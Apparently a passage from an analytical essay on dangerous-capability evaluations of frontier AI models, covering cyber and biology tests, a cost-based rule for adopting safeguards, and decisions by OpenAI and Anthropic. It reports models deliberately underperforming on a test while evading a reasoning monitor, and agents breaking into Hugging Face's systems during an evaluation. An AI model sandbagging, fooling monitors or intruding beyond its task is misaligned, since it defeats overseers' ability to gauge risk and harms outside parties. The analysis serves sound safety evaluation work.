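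Finally, a failure counts only if the model was trying to succeed. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous capabilities, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI therefore couldn't count on noticing if Astra underperformed without being told to, though these results don't show that it does.

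### Ruling a danger in

The opposite argument, that a model has a dangerous ability because it passed the test with help, leaves out f, the chance that an attacker reaches the point where the test begins. In the table's third row, a model that scores 90% on the test gives the attacker a 4.5% chance of success once f is included.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench after receiving the source code, a description of the flaw, the developers' fix, and both the vulnerable and the repaired program. Apart from the help that memory gave, the score is strong evidence about attackers who work from published fixes. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has reported, and this test can't show whether the model would find one because it supplies the flaw.

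OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first built a newer version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI then gave Astra real products to attack without specifying a flaw. Those runs supplied the missing step, at least for an attacker who already has the product's source code.

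Earlier cyber warnings depended more on closed tests. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. The rating doesn't prove the forecast right, because OpenAI made both.

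Biology still lacks open-world evidence. Astra beat the expert mark on three of the four question sets when refusals were counted as correct answers. OpenAI rates it High as a precaution and says that laboratory uplift studies may change that conclusion. The question sets show that Astra can diagnose many laboratory problems when someone describes them clearly, but a novice might not know which details to describe or might have chosen an unworkable project.

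### The case for acting on closed-world evidence

A defender of closed tests can reply that attackers often get the candidate set at little or no cost. Maintainers publish their fixes, and an employer has the staff list. Fort's scanner went through the whole FreeBSD kernel, and all his scans and tests together cost less than $100. For attackers like these, f is close to 100% and the closed score is roughly right.

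The reply is strongest for software. Updates take time to reach most systems, so a published fix remains useful to attackers for a while, and automatic checks can filter out many false alarms. The reply is weaker for identifying people, because a stranger searching a million accounts has no staff list to narrow the search and no easy way to check whether the author is among the candidates. In biology, nobody has measured how easily a novice could get a list of feasible projects.

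The other half of the reply is that waiting for open-world proof may take too long. Let L be the cost of adopting safeguards too late, U the cost of adopting them unnecessarily, and p the probability that the model is above the threshold. Safeguards are worth adopting when

p > U ÷ (U + L)

If acting too late would do 20 times as much harm as being unnecessarily careful, the developer should act whenever p is above about 5%. Even without proof that the model is dangerous, the developer needs good evidence that it isn't before it can safely go without the safeguards.

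Suppose the developer starts with p at 10%, and a closed test is easy enough that 95% of models above the threshold would pass, along with half of those below it. A pass raises p to 17% and a failure lowers it to 1%, so a failure justifies going without the safeguards. But if a strict answer key or a few impossible tasks mean that only 70% of models above the threshold would pass, a failure leaves p at 6%, and the developer should keep the safeguards. The faults in the ruling-out argument can therefore change the decision even when the test is right most of the time.

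Safeguards have drawbacks, though. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, and it warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. Also, once every leading model scores close to 100% on a closed test, a pass no longer helps a developer decide which models need stricter safeguards, or when it can relax them.

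How long a developer would have to wait for open-world results varies widely. OpenAI's open searches took Astra between 12 and 41 hours per product. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it in less than a day, so a cyber test that already exists causes little delay. Active Site's biology trial took eight weeks of laboratory sessions and still left a wide range of possible answers. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger in biology than in cyber, if the cyber tests are ready before the model is.

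### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold, though it had not established that it had. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month allowed the lighter safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so Anthropic had to show that the danger was absent before using them.

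Open-world evidence would probably not have changed this decision, though this is an inference because nobody ran such a test at the time. A test would have needed a convincing negative result to delay the safeguards. The closest result came later, from Active Site's trial, in which novices could use several models, including Opus 4. The trial found no visible benefit on the main outcome, but its confidence interval for uplift reached 2.62. Anthropic's small planning trial had estimated uplift at 2.53. The two trials measured different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a trial that can't exclude a 2.6-fold improvement would hardly have shown that the model was "sufficiently far away".

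A trial with far more than 153 novices and a clearly negative result could have justified adopting the safeguards later, but Anthropic would have had to hold back the model or release it with lighter safeguards while the trial ran. There is little sign that an open test would have led Anthropic to adopt them earlier, because its 2024 trial with experts found no significant uplift from an earlier model.

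### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. The July version of the policy has no cyber threshold. If version 3.1 had none either, Anthropic made the decision on grounds other than a cyber threshold in the policy.

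Much of the published evidence was already open-world, including the searches of whole projects and the ten fully patched programs that Mythos took over. More such evidence probably wouldn't have changed the decision to restrict the model, although Anthropic hasn't published how it weighed each result.

With closed tests alone, Mythos might have been restricted later or not at all. When Fort supplied the vulnerable FreeBSD function, all eight of his small models spotted the flaw, and on AISI's expert puzzles Mythos scored slightly below GPT-5.5. Someone who saw only those results could have concluded that Mythos was unexceptional. This is also an inference, because Anthropic had other closed results, including some on building attacks, where Mythos stood out.

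Further open-world evidence could have affected how long the restriction lasted and what it covered. If cheap scanners find serious flaws about as well as Mythos does, keeping Mythos from the public does little to stop attackers from finding those flaws, though it could still stop them from using Mythos to turn the flaws into complete attacks. A fair comparison would require running both on the same unsearched code and having experts judge every report. Nobody had published such a comparison when Anthropic made its decision.

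### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This assessment was based on expert judgement and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls, for example by isolating test environments and pausing work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

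The open searches came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

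Two products are a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems. If OpenAI had drawn them at random, two successes out of two would show with 95% confidence only that Astra could break into at least 22% of such systems. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them. In Irregular's wider set, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, which is further but inconclusive evidence that Astra meets the threshold. The rating still seems right, because missing a dangerous capability would be worse than overstating one, and the framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened". Astra's success on Zero Energy three months later also supports the rating.

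Based on the dates, requiring open-world evidence before taking any action would have delayed the tighter controls by up to 25 days, if the open searches settled the rating. Running the searches sooner might have brought the formal rating forward by a few weeks, since each run took less than two days, but this inference ignores preparation time, which OpenAI doesn't report. An earlier rating could have mattered because OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. However, OpenAI had set new safety requirements for that run by then, so an earlier rating might have changed nothing.

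One open-world result slowed Astra's training before anyone asked whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. During an ExploitGym evaluation, agents running other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The break-in was not a planned test, and no capability threshold required the pause.
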